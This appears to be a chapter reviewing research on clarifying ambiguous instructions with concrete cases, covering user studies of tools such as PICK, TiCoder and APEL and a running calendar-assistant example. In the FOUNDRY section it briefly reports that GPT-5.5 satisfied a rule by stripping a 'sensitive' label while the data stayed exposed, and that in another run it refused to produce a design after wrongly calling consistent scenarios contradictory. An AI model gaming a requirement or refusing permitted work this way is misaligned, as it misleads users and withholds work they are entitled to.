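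A wrong choice among options gives no such warning. Barnaby and colleagues couldn't analyse the students' mistakes on multiple-choice questions because a wrong selection doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Socrates also acts on each answer immediately, so one wrong answer permanently discards the intended program. It needed about four questions per task on tables and images. If each answer is right 88.5% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all four right is 61%. At the 64.1% accuracy for producing outputs, it would be 17%. Choosing is much better, but a tool that asks several questions still needs a way to recover from mistakes, such as PICK's rule of dropping a candidate only after two votes against it.

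### Two cases side by side

Prasad and colleagues had PICK show two concrete cases at a time because of research into perceptual learning, which James and Eleanor Gibson began in the 1950s. People become better at telling similar things apart, such as wines at a tasting, when they compare them side by side. Later work on *contrasting cases* applies this to teaching. A teacher picks examples that differ in only one respect, so that students notice a feature they would otherwise overlook. Examples that fit a concept and examples that don't both help.

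If two candidates each accept cases that the other rejects, PICK can show one case of each kind. If one accepts everything the other does and more, PICK can show one case that both accept and one that only the broader candidate accepts. B is the broader of the two calendar readings, so an assistant following PICK would show Monday's call with only a client next to Tuesday's meeting with two colleagues and a client, and ask about each. The answer about Monday doesn't help decide between A and B, but showing that call is meant to draw the user's attention to the colleagues, who are the reason Tuesday is different.

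If Monday's call is a routine update and Tuesday's meeting is a contract negotiation, the user may notice the contract instead of the colleagues. PICK has a setting that highlights the characters where two strings differ. It also keeps all earlier decisions on the screen so the user can spot and change one that doesn't fit the rest. In the studies by Prasad et al., people changed earlier decisions only occasionally.

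None of those studies compared showing two cases with showing one, so the argument for pairs depends on the research about learning. The students in that research were trying to find out what a concept already means, whereas PICK's users decide what their own instruction means. It is good teaching to point students to the relevant feature, but drawing an undecided user's attention to the colleagues may influence the decision.

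### Who writes the options

The same worry applies more strongly to questions with options, because whoever writes the options decides which possibilities the user considers. Ferrario and Stantcheva, in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, point out that a fixed list of survey answers can leave out relevant ones and suggest others that people wouldn't have thought of. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025), a paper on simulating surveys with language models, argues similarly for letting people answer in their own words, particularly when nobody knows the full range of answers in advance. An assistant that has misunderstood an instruction doesn't know the full range of answers either.

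Lists are popular for good reasons, though. According to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*, choosing from a list is easier and quicker than writing an answer, and fewer people skip the question.

Socrates guarantees that its options cover all the candidate programs, but the candidates may not include what the user wants. The proof that it finds the right program assumes that this program is among the candidates, as it always was in the tests. The question about Alice's photo offers "None of the above", but that answer fits one of the four candidates, a program that blurs everyone except the leftmost person. A user who picks it because the intended reading is missing would therefore push Socrates towards another wrong program. Barnaby and colleagues describe no step for writing new candidates after such an answer.

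The wording can steer people even when the list is complete. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews evidence on the order of alternatives and on *acquiescence*, people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. A user in a hurry may answer "yes" to "Should I cancel it?" and also to "Should I keep it?" The review also covers balanced questions, which mention both sides. A user at least can't answer "Should I cancel it or keep it?" by simply agreeing.

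Zheng and colleagues went further in their experiment on everyday decisions by presenting every option with a benefit and a drawback. In the calendar example, the assistant might say, "If you cancel it, you lose the hour with your colleagues, and if you keep it, the client still comes." This tells the user more about the consequences, but someone still has to choose which ones to mention, and the assistant could have said instead that cancelling frees an hour.

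### Ways around the options

The usual remedy is to let people reject all the options. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a tool that its model Claude uses to ask users multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options. Where a visual comparison helps, for instance between page layouts, the tool can attach a preview to each option so that users choose between results instead of descriptions. The documentation advises developers to add an "Other" choice that accepts text, because Claude's options "won't always cover what users want". LangChain's toolkit for building agents includes a similar tool, whose instructions, *ASK USER TOOL DESCRIPTION*, say that the "Other" choice is built in.

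"Other" is better than "None of the above" because it lets the user write an answer. A user who writes "keep it, but uninvite the client" gives the assistant a new reading to work with. But this depends on the user noticing that an option is missing. Someone who knows exactly what should happen on Tuesday will notice, while someone who hasn't thought about it may find "keep it" good enough and never consider uninviting the client. Users can also choose the nearest option because clicking is faster than writing.

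People who can't decide need an "unsure" option. If the tool requires an answer, they will guess, and the tool will treat the guess as a preference. PICK lets users mark a case as unsure, continue with others and come back later, and people in its studies used the button. In the calendar example, the assistant could keep Tuesday's meeting for now and ask again on Monday. But "unsure" doesn't show whether the user is undecided, doesn't care or didn't understand the question, and if they didn't understand it, asking again in the same words won't help.

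PICK also lets people change the case. Prasad and colleagues report that seeing a string from the software sometimes inspires users to alter it slightly to make it more interesting. Users can also add their own examples, and if they run out of candidates, they can rewrite the original description. PICK then sends their decisions to the language model, which writes new candidates. PICK checks each of these against all the earlier decisions, so the user's work isn't lost. On the calendar, a user who sees Tuesday's meeting might reply, "Keep that one, but what about Thursday, when the only colleague is our intern?" Neither A nor B treats the intern differently from other colleagues, so the user has pointed the assistant to a reading it had missed.

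Having users come up with their own cases, instead of judging ones they are given, is the best protection against a missing reading, because it can produce readings that nobody had thought of. It also requires the most from users, so it will mostly help people who care enough about the outcome to experiment.

When the result is short, the assistant can avoid most of these problems by asking without offering options. It could ask, "On Tuesday you're meeting two colleagues and a client. What should I do with that meeting?" This gives the person no list that could be incomplete and no proposal to agree with. The reply takes a few words, so the mistakes people made when typing tables and searching photos are unlikely. For a long table or a batch of edited photos, the user study is a good reason to show finished results and let the person choose one or write something else.

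The assistant still influences the answer by choosing which meeting to ask about. A user who is first asked about Tuesday's meeting, with two colleagues and a client, may decide that mixed meetings should stay. The same user might have decided that mixed meetings should go if the first example had been a meeting with nine clients and one colleague.

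## What user studies found about the results

When the assistant asks about Tuesday's meeting, the result that matters is whether the right meetings get cancelled. Several studies have measured something similar: whether people who judged concrete cases ended up with the right program, formula or database query. They usually did better than people who had to read the code or formulas. But a calendar assistant would otherwise ask a clear verbal question, which is harder to improve on than code or formulas.

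### Regular expressions

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK, which narrows down candidate expressions by having people accept or reject strings. The participants were workers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific who had some programming experience. One group of 50 read four candidates for each description and chose one, or answered that none was right. Two more groups of 50 used PICK, one with the candidates visible and the other with them hidden. The table shows how many people got each problem right. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that only read the candidates.

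| Problem | Read the candidates | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's | 22% | 60%* | 72%* |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84%* |
| Dates | 26% | 70%* | 66%* |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The results for words and dates would be very unlikely to occur by chance (p < 0.001). The result for times is weaker, with p = 0.024 in only one of the two PICK groups, and Prasad and colleagues describe that problem as showing no significant difference. PICK made little difference on variable names.

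The mistakes show why reading the candidates was hard. In the first problem, the expression had to match words of at least two letters with a "b" in every even position. Of the 50 people who read the candidates, 19 chose an expression that matches only words of even length. It wrongly rejects "aba", but someone reading the expression has no particular reason to think of that word.

In the dates problem, none of the four candidates was right, but the participants didn't know this. Of the 50 readers, 32 chose one of the candidates, and 19 of those chose the same one. That expression swaps the long and short months, so it accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. Someone who doesn't know regular expressions could still see that "04/31/2026" isn't a real date. None of the 13 readers who regularly use regular expressions got both the words problem and the dates problem right.

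The dates result may overstate how well PICK works, though, because some people may have solved the problem by accident. The right outcome was to eliminate every candidate, and a careless user whose decisions contradict each other can do that too. In pilot rounds, when PICK dropped a candidate after a single vote against it, many people eliminated everything, so the final studies required two votes.

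Averaged over the four problems, readers were right 40% of the time, compared with 64% for people who used PICK with the candidates visible and 70% for those who used it with the candidates hidden. The difference between the two PICK groups was not significant on any problem, although 44 of the 50 people in each group found the list of candidates useful or, if it was hidden from them, thought it would be.

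### Access policies and temporal logic

Prasad and colleagues used the same three conditions for access-control policies, again with 50 people in each. One policy governed who could view and grade assignments in a course where a teaching assistant could also be a student. PICK's users judged individual access requests.

| Policy | Read the candidates | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
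|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66%* | 70%* |
| Grading | 46% | 68%* | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

PICK's users did better on all three policies, by 14 to 30 points, but about a third of their results were still wrong. The grading results of 68% and 66% fall on either side of the significance threshold, so readers shouldn't rely too much on the asterisks.

PICK's users also made different mistakes from the readers. They were two to four times as likely to reject every policy, while readers who made a mistake usually chose a policy close to the right one. A user with no policy knows that something has gone wrong and can start again, but a policy that is almost right may let the wrong people open a file for months before anyone notices. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test whether the difference was significant.

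The third study used linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events. Fifty crowdworkers, whom the researchers didn't expect to know the notation, judged whether sequences of coloured lights fit three rules, such as "red is on in exactly one state". The candidate formulas, some of them wrong, came from two earlier studies in which people trained in the logic had written them. The crowdworkers ended with the right formula 56.0% of the time, while the trained participants had written it 43.3% of the time in one study and 44.0% in the other.

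Most of that advantage comes from the "exactly one state" rule, on which the novices did much better. The other two rules showed no significant difference. The trained participants also had a harder task, because they had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices' candidates included a correct one. The study shows that people without training can find the right formula about as often as trained people can write it, but not that showing people cases makes them better than experts.

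Finding the formula took many decisions.

| Rule | Candidates | Fewest perfect answers that could suffice | Median decisions, people who were right | Median decisions, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue follows red | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Red goes off and stays off | 7 | 3 | 16 | 10 |
| Red in exactly one state | 9 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

The third column assumes that every answer is right and splits the candidates as evenly as possible. PICK needed more answers partly because it guards against mistakes. In these studies, it selected a candidate only after at least four votes in its favour. On the second rule, people who ended with a wrong result had typically made fewer decisions than those who were right.

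Fourteen decisions may be reasonable for a formula that will control a robot, but would probably be too many for an instruction about cancelling meetings. Prasad and colleagues didn't report how long the decisions took because they couldn't tell whether people were doing something else as well. They mention only that the policy and temporal logic sessions took about 30 minutes on average, including the tutorial and three problems.

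### Judging tests for a program

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, applied the idea to ordinary Python code. Their tool, TiCoder, works as follows:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs for the user's request, and a set of tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program. It scores a test by dividing the smaller of the two groups, the programs that pass and those that fail, by the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test that every program passes scores 0.
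3. It shows the user the test with the highest score. The user can accept it, reject it or answer that the input isn't valid. In a second version of the tool, the user supplies the right output after rejecting a wrong one.
4. It drops the programs that conflict with the answer, then repeats from the third step.
5. At the end, it returns the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass, along with the tests the user approved.

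Suppose someone wants a function that recognises lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should match. If the user wants exactly two groups of letters, they answer no, and TiCoder discards every candidate program that accepts the string.

A useless question can also get the highest score. For one function that takes a list of numbers, the test with the highest score used an empty list. Of 80 different programs, 8 passed it, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. TiCoder leaves crashes out of the score, so the test got 8/11, or 0.73. The function's author had never meant the function to handle an empty list, so the only correct answer was that the input isn't valid, and that answer removes no programs.

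The user study had 15 participants, all Microsoft staff or PhD students. Each did three short tasks, and each task came with five programs, only one of which was right. For one task, participants received only the five programs. For another, they first accepted or rejected two tests, and for the third, they first supplied the outputs of two tests. Correct answers removed one or two of the wrong programs, and participants then had to find the right one among the rest. They could run the code.

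| | Programs only | Accept or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

For accuracy, only the increase from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants reported a significantly lower workload with both kinds of question. The differences in time could be due to chance, but answering the tests evidently didn't add much time, probably because participants then had fewer programs to read.

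Having fewer programs to choose from can't explain the whole gain in accuracy. Someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time with five programs and at most 33% with three. The tests probably also helped people see what to look for in the remaining code. In one task, the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence" confused several participants. Those without tests struggled to ask the interviewer about it until they made up an example, while those with tests could point to one.

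The difference between accepting a test and supplying its output is about three people, so it is weak evidence by itself, but one task shows how it can arise. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 filled in accepted it. Half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3, presumably because they had forgotten about 0. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the test had proposed 3, people might have accepted that too. In another task, everyone rejected both proposed outputs, which were wrong, but those mistakes were easier to see.

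If a user answers incorrectly about a test, TiCoder removes every correct program, and the user can succeed only by noticing that none of the remaining programs is correct. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a test.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026), one of TiCoder's developers, describes this as a small-scale study and lists going beyond benchmark problems among the open challenges.

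### When software gives the answers

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on 427 problems from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, using the reference solution to simulate a user's answers. Seven models each wrote 100 programs and 50 tests per problem. With GPT-4-32k on MBPP, most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first test. The share of problems for which the top program was right rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after the simulated user accepted or rejected one test, and to 83.7% after five. When the simulated user also supplied the right output, the share was 84.8% after one test and 85.8% after five.

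The paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points from five tests with supplied outputs, but the gains in the results it lists for the seven models on the two benchmarks average 33.5 points. The gain was 16 to 22 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two versions of GPT-4, and 35 to 54 for the other four models. Some of the gain may not come from the answers. The baseline is the chance that a single random program is right, whereas TiCoder picks the best of 100 programs by running tests on them, which could help even without any answers.

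For every model in these simulations, supplying the output worked better than accepting or rejecting a test, but with people it seemed to work worse. The simulated answers came from a reference solution, which doesn't make mistakes such as overlooking 0. The simulations therefore include the benefit of the extra information in a supplied output, but not the extra mistakes people make when supplying it. Fakhoury and colleagues call their simulated results an upper bound for this reason. The same caution applies to the programming tests by Kobalczyk and colleagues, where supplying a result also worked better.

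### Database queries for people who can't program

In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2023) recruited 11 university students who couldn't have read the candidate queries, because they had never used the query language SQL and weren't studying computer science. The students had to identify the right query for each of 240 questions about databases.

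One task is to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. An incorrect query that looks right even to an expert lists the first names of all cat owners and of all dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. If Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, this query returns "Alice". The tool, APEL, builds a tiny database containing those two students and prompts the user to choose the correct output.

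APEL has OpenAI's Codex model write many queries and keeps the 16 most common ones that behave differently. It generates large random databases, picks the one whose answer should reveal the most, and deletes records at random while trying to keep it informative. The databases participants saw had 8 records on average. Participants chose among up to six outputs or "none of the above", and answered up to three questions about each query.

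Unlike TiCoder, APEL doesn't discard a query after one conflicting answer. It multiplies each query's probability by the chance that the person would have given that answer if the query were right:

P(query | answer) ∝ P(query) × P(answer | query).

During the study, APEL's calculations were based on the assumption that people answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random. Afterwards, Zhong and colleagues estimated each person's reliability from how often that person agreed with the others and with Codex. Individual answers were right 72% of the time.

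| Difficulty | Codex's first choice | With one person's answers | With everyone's answers | A right query among the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 75% | 83% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 71% | 80% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 65% | 73% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 49% | 47% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 67% | 75% | 88% |

Accuracy rose from 59% to 75%, matching that of the database experts who originally wrote queries for these questions. But an average of 2.5 people worked on each question, and an assistant normally has one user. With one randomly chosen person's answers, accuracy was only 67%, and on easy questions it was slightly lower than without asking anyone. This fits the earlier calculation that asking is worthwhile only if the answer is more reliable than the assistant's own guess. The one-person figure comes from a cruder method that eliminated conflicting queries outright, so weighting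 a single person's answers might improve accuracy somewhat.

The comparison with experts may favour APEL, because the standard for scoring answers was produced with APEL's own questions. Two of the researchers used APEL to correct the experts' queries, changing 61 of the 240, and the experts' score of 75% is the share they left unchanged. The researchers kept the original query whenever a question was ambiguous, and the dataset's maintainer agreed with the corrections.

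The corrections also show that small cases can reveal mistakes to people who already know the query language. The experts' query for "Who is the youngest person?" returned one name even if two people were equally young, which is obvious when the database contains a tie.

Zhong and colleagues describe several kinds of question that people found hard:

- Some required arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456 or averaging eight nine-digit numbers. A database can be small and still take a lot of work.
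- Some were vague. Asked to count Kyle's friends in a database with two students called Kyle, people spent a long time guessing what the question meant.
- Some databases contradicted common sense. To separate a query that sorts by birthday from one that sorts by age, APEL needed people whose ages didn't match their birthdays.

Participants also complained of boredom after one or two hours of questions about other people's data. The trouble with Kyle might disappear in ordinary use, since a person who had asked about Kyle would know which one they meant, but the trouble with arithmetic would remain. In a simulation with perfect answers, APEL reached 91%, compared with 72% for Codex's first choice. That test used a larger set of questions and the experts' uncorrected queries, so the 91% isn't strictly comparable with the 75%, but human error clearly accounts for much of the gap.

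### What the cases competed with

An older study found an even larger effect. In *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples*, Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues (2020) had 12 computer science students write regular expressions with a tool called REGAE. Each student did one task with the full tool and one with a reduced version, with a 15-minute limit on each. All 12 succeeded with the full tool, in an average of 7.3 minutes. Only 4 succeeded with the reduced version, and the average time was 12.5 minutes, counting 15 minutes for students who ran out of time. Their confidence in the result was 7 on a seven-point scale with the full tool and 3.5 with the reduced version.

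But the full tool also generated similar and unusual strings for the students to inspect, and let them mark which characters in an example had to stay the same and which could vary. All 12 students said they appreciated the marking most, so we can't tell from this study how much the generated strings contributed. With the reduced version, students had to read the expressions, mark which parts they wanted and invent their own counterexamples, which many found slow or confusing.

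The other studies have a milder form of the same weakness. They compared PICK with reading formulas, TiCoder with reading programs, and APEL with a model's first guess. These comparisons make sense for tools that would otherwise give people a list of candidates, but an assistant would describe the calendar user's two options in plain English, not show two filters written in code. None of these studies included a plain-English question like that, which takes no technical knowledge to answer. Prasad and colleagues also chose not to compare PICK with other example-based tools because, they said, those tools divide up the work too differently.

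No published experiment seems to compare a separating case with a good verbal question about the same two readings, though several come close. The Socrates study compared choosing an answer with producing one, and Zheng and colleagues compared asking verbal questions with asking none. GATE (see "Instructions that cannot be run as programs") tried both example cases and verbal questions, but it used them to learn people's general preferences and didn't choose the cases to separate two known readings.

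*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, by Mayer, Soares and colleagues, is probably the closest study to this question. It tested two versions of a tool for extracting data from text files. One version found places in the user's own file where the candidate programs disagreed and asked what the output should be there. The other let users browse the programs, with each part paraphrased in English, and pick alternatives. Both versions significantly reduced errors, and neither took longer than working without them. People slightly preferred the version that asked questions and were a little more confident in its results.

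This is some evidence that plain English descriptions can work about as well as cases. But Mayer and colleagues suspect that another difference between the versions explains the preference. The tool asked its questions unprompted, whereas users had to open the list of programs themselves and recognise that something was wrong. An assistant that described the choice unprompted would remove that disadvantage.

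In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether general statements about what a function returns, written as code, were correct. They recognised 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. Explanations in English didn't help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation.

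One incorrect statement concerned a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function returns [1], but the statement requires [1, 1]. Anyone who saw that case would probably spot the problem, but the participants weren't shown it because Kaufman and colleagues tested explanations, not cases. The statements were also much harder to read than a sentence about meetings, so the result is more a warning about general descriptions of code than about verbal questions as a whole.

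### Goals that belonged to someone else

The researchers who studied PICK, TiCoder, APEL and REGAE told participants what to aim for and then graded the result. That makes accuracy easy to measure, but it removes much of the problem that a separating case is meant to solve. PICK's participants read that dates needed two digits for the month and four for the year. TiCoder's participants read a clearer version of the underscore task than the original benchmark's, and could ask the interviewer about anything they didn't understand. These participants had to find the program that matched a fairly clear description, whereas the calendar user wrote an unclear one and may not know it.

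Prasad and colleagues deliberately left out badly worded descriptions. They couldn't decide what a right answer would be, and a description they had made unclear themselves might not have made sense to participants. A right answer is hard to define because researchers can't see a person's intention, and an undecided person may not have one until they see the case. One solution would be to let people use the result for a while and count how often they change it.

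The assigned goals could bias the results in either direction. People know and care more about their own calendars than about an invented database, so they might answer more accurately than these participants did. But participants could reread the description whenever they were unsure. Users who are unsure what they meant have no such description, so they might answer less accurately.

A direct comparison would also need more people than any of these studies had. With 50 people in each group, as in PICK's studies, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 25 percentage points or more. The difference in results between showing a separating case and asking a clear verbal question is probably smaller. If 80% of people ended up with the right meetings after the verbal question and 90% did after seeing Tuesday's meeting, researchers would need about 200 people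 in each group for the same chance of detecting the difference.

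## Using the answer beyond the case that was shown

Software developers have long written requirements as concrete cases, a practice known as *specification by example*. For a bookshop's delivery policy, they might list several orders and the delivery charge for each. Martin Fowler (2004) says in *Specification By Example* that such cases are much easier to come up with than general rules, especially for people who don't program. But he warns that examples "only highlight a few points, you have to infer the generalizations yourself".

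An assistant has the same problem after the calendar user answers. "Keep Tuesday's meeting" settles what happens on Tuesday and rules out reading B, which would cancel that meeting. It doesn't show that reading A is correct, because other rules would also keep the meeting.

### Rules that fit the same answer

Under Reading A, Tuesday's meeting stays because it includes at least one colleague. But the meeting includes two, so the user's answer to keep it also fits "keep meetings with more than one colleague" and "keep meetings on Tuesdays". The user may also want to keep just this meeting, with no rule in mind.

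If the instruction covers only next week, the assistant usually doesn't need to know the user's reason. There are no other mixed meetings, so it can keep Tuesday's and cancel the client calls. If the instruction also covers later weeks, the assistant needs to know which of the three rules to follow, because they can give different results.

| Later meeting | Reading A | More than one colleague | Tuesdays |
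|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, two colleagues and a client | Keep | Keep | Cancel |
| Thursday, one colleague and a client | Keep | Cancel | Cancel |
| Tuesday, a client only | Cancel | Cancel | Keep |

Thursday's meeting is the best second case because it would be kept only under reading A. The first case should be ordinary, but a second case that tests an inferred rule should have only a colleague's presence in common with the first and differ in the day, the client and the number of people. If the user keeps the second meeting too, those details probably didn't matter. If the user cancels it, the assistant knows that reading A is too broad but not which difference was responsible, and may have to change one detail at a time to find out.

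*Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks* (Nandan and Kumar, 2025) tested whether a model can infer the right rule from such answers. In the paper's system, ARHF, a model writes one program from an unclear description. The model and a program-analysis tool then propose inputs that may reveal the ambiguity. For each input, the programmer sees the program's output and either accepts it or supplies the correct one. The model then rewrites the program to fit the corrections.

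One task is to find the position of the smallest digit in a string, but the instructions don't cover strings with no digits. Suppose the programmer wants the program to return the string's length in that case. For an empty string, the right output is 0, which also fits the rule "return 0". For "abcde", the right output is 5, and the two answers together suggest the length. When this was the intended reading, ARHF produced the right program in all 25 runs.

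It did much worse on two other tasks, for different reasons. The first was to count the digits in a number, and the intended reading counted each different digit once, so 122 would give 2. ARHF's inputs always distinguished this reading from the ordinary count, but in all 25 runs the model wrote a program for the ordinary count, contradicting the corrections it had just received. ARHF can catch this mistake by running the new program on the corrected inputs, and then try again, but Nandan and Kumar didn't use retries in the test.

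The other task was to find the "first vowel" in a string, and the intended program returned the vowel that comes first in the alphabet. ARHF never produced the intended program in 100 runs, and 95 of its programs returned the vowel that comes first in the string. Only 12 runs included an input on which these two readings give different outputs. So in most runs the wrong program matched every answer, and only another case could have revealed the mistake.

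ARHF ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an old model. Newer models are probably better at following examples, but even a better model can't identify which of two rules the user wants if the answers fit both.

### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

*Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) describes FOUNDRY, a tool for designing how the parts of an application respond to each other. In one application, messages that fail processing go into a separate queue, which must not contain any message labeled "sensitive". Given only this requirement, GPT-5.5 met it in two of three runs by removing the label, which left the sensitive data in the queue.

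FOUNDRY therefore also collects scenarios, which are short sequences of events that the user accepts or rejects. The model receives them as guidance, and a solver then checks that the finished design allows every accepted scenario and prevents every rejected one.

A design can pass that check and still be wrong. In one version of the application, labelling a failed message as sensitive should make the system retry all the other failed messages and then delete the sensitive one. The scenario for this had two failed messages, and in all three runs GPT-5.5 wrote a rule that retried the others only if exactly two messages had failed. After Cunha added a scenario with three, all three runs produced the intended design. Claude Fable 5 got all 12 designs in the study right from the original scenarios, with one try at each. Stronger models may therefore need fewer examples.

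The opposite mistake is to apply a rule too widely. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns corrections of its answers into reusable programs and queries. Corrections on 299 questions raised its average F1 on 1,201 new questions from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a rule it had learned from a neighbouring group of questions. Since the corrections came from reference answers, the fault lay in how the system generalized from them.

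*RuleChef* (2026) describes a tool that turns corrections into editable rules and includes a precaution against this. The tool's prompt tells the model to answer "what else could this match?" before writing a rule, and to narrow the rule if it would match anything else. That should prevent mistakes like the one with the anti-VEGF drugs, but it may encourage rules as narrow as "exactly two failed messages". A calendar assistant could use the same question without narrowing the rule on its own. It could apply reading A to the next three months, list the mixed meetings it would keep, and look for any that the user might want to cancel.

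### Showing another case or stating the rule

Collecting cases until only one rule fits can take a long time. Cunha had GPT-5.5 propose scenarios for each of the 12 designs, then classified them as a user would. FOUNDRY produced the intended design in all three runs for 5 of the 12 designs with 10 classified scenarios, and for 9 with 20. It usually failed because GPT-5.5 had never proposed a scenario that mattered.

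A sentence can cover many cases at once. Cunha also tried describing the designs in words, and ended each description with "All other problematic behaviors must be forbidden". In the two larger applications, Cunha had to reject five to seven scenarios per design to express the same thing. But the model didn't always follow the descriptions. They consistently led to the intended design on the first attempt for 8 of the 12 designs, compared with 10 for a small set of handwritten scenarios. Since one person wrote the descriptions, the scenarios and the designs, this difference isn't strong evidence for either method.

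Advice for software developers is to give both a rule and examples. Adzic (2010), in *anatomy of a good acceptance test*, recommends introducing examples with a short statement of the rule, so that readers don't have to work it out from the data. The examples then show what happens in unusual cases and make the rule testable. Manning, a publisher of programming books, says in a chapter guide that inferring the intended behaviour from examples alone can be difficult or impossible.

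It makes sense for the calendar assistant to show a second case when it has a specific, plausible rival rule in mind and a meeting on which the two rules differ is likely to come up. The rule "more than one colleague" meets these conditions if the user often sees clients with one colleague. The rule "keep meetings on Tuesdays" probably doesn't, unless the user is known to treat Tuesdays differently.

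Once the assistant has ruled out the other plausible readings, it should state the rule, especially if the rule will apply to many meetings that aren't in the calendar yet. It should also mention a consequence the user hasn't seen, so that they are less likely to approve the rule automatically: "From now on, I'll keep any meeting that includes a colleague. That means keeping the one on the 14th, where it's just you, the intern and a supplier." If the user objects to keeping that meeting, the assistant has found another case where the rule differs from what the user meant, without asking a separate question.

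### Wrong and inconsistent answers

In the examples so far, the user has answered every question correctly. If the user misreads the question about Tuesday and answers "keep" instead of "cancel", the assistant will infer the wrong rule and may follow it for months.

PICK allows for mistakes by dropping a candidate only after two votes against it. In early trials, when one vote was enough, Prasad and colleagues found that a large share of participants eliminated every candidate, including the right one if there was one. After they raised the threshold to two, that share fell by an average of 27%, ranging from 4% to 52% across the problems and the two versions of the tool. These figures come from pilot rounds of 10 people at a time, and the paper doesn't say whether they are percentage points, so they indicate the direction of the effect better than its size.

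Requiring a second vote against a reading before eliminating it makes the intended reading much more likely to survive the user's mistakes. At the 88.5% accuracy from the Socrates study, and assuming independent mistakes, its chance of surviving four answers rises from 61% to 93%, and its chance of surviving eight rises from 38% to 77%. But wrong readings also survive longer, so the user has to answer more questions.

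Sometimes there aren't enough cases for two votes. Because a* and a+ differ only on the empty string, PICK could never collect a second vote. It lowers the threshold to the number of separating cases available, so a single mistake can decide the result. Next week's calendar has the same problem, because Tuesday's meeting is the only mixed one. The assistant can't ask about another, but it can give the user a chance to notice a mistake by confirming the result before acting: "I'll cancel the six client calls and keep Tuesday's meeting."

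Answers that seem to conflict may also be correct. In one FOUNDRY run, the user had accepted deleting the whole queue when it contained one failed message and rejected doing so when it contained two. GPT-5.5 declared the scenarios inconsistent and refused to produce a design. But both answers fit the intended rule, which was to delete the queue only if it held no other messages.

The calendar user could likewise keep Tuesday's meeting with two colleagues and cancel Thursday's with one. Neither A nor B fits both answers, but "keep meetings with more than one colleague" does. Before treating an answer as a mistake, the assistant should look for a reasonable rule that fits all the user's answers. It can then check that rule by asking, "Are you cancelling Thursday's because only one colleague is coming?"

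### When no candidate is left

If the assistant had considered only A and B, and dropped a reading after a single conflicting answer, those two answers would have ruled out both. Prasad and colleagues regard this outcome as useful. It can mean that the user made a mistake, that the model never produced a suitable candidate, or that the user hasn't decided what they want. In each case, a model that returned a single program without checking could easily have returned a wrong one, and the user would have had no warning.

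The three causes call for different responses. If the user made a mistake, correcting it can restore a candidate. If all the decisions look right, the user can rewrite the request, and PICK then applies the earlier decisions to the new candidates. Prasad and colleagues found this reuse "immensely valuable" in practice.

In the calendar example, the user might now write, "Cancel meetings with outsiders unless at least two colleagues are coming." The assistant can run a new filter on the meetings the user has already judged. If the filter keeps Tuesday's meeting and cancels Thursday's, as the user did, the user doesn't have to answer either question again. If it cancels both, the model has misread the new request, and the assistant can correct the filter before showing it to anyone.

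But old answers can go out of date, because someone who rewrites a request may have changed their mind and not just their wording. If the new request is "Cancel everything with outsiders, the office is closed", the earlier decision to keep Tuesday's meeting no longer applies. The assistant could mistake the conflict for a fault in its filter and keep the meeting. If the new wording clearly contradicts an old answer, the assistant should follow the new wording and mention the change, but it should ask if it is unclear which one the user wants.

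### Keeping the case as a check

The assistant can keep using the answer after the task is finished. In specification by example, developers keep their examples as tests and run them whenever the program changes. Fowler calls this a double check because the program and its tests express the same requirement in different ways, so a mistake in one is likely to conflict with the other. He acknowledges that a program could pass by simply storing the expected answers, but replies that tests are always incomplete, so people also need other ways to communicate.

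TiCoder keeps the tests its user approved. Mitsui also records which open question each case settled, and calls this record a *decision pin*. In the sphere example, the pin would contain the open question (how to treat a negative radius), the input −2 and the result the person chose. The software can show the pin to a model as an instruction and run it as a test.

To see how well the records work as tests, Mitsui applied them to 703 programs that two models had written without seeing the records. The benchmark had its own input for determining which reading each program followed. The two methods gave the same result for 96% of one model's programs and 97% of the other's.

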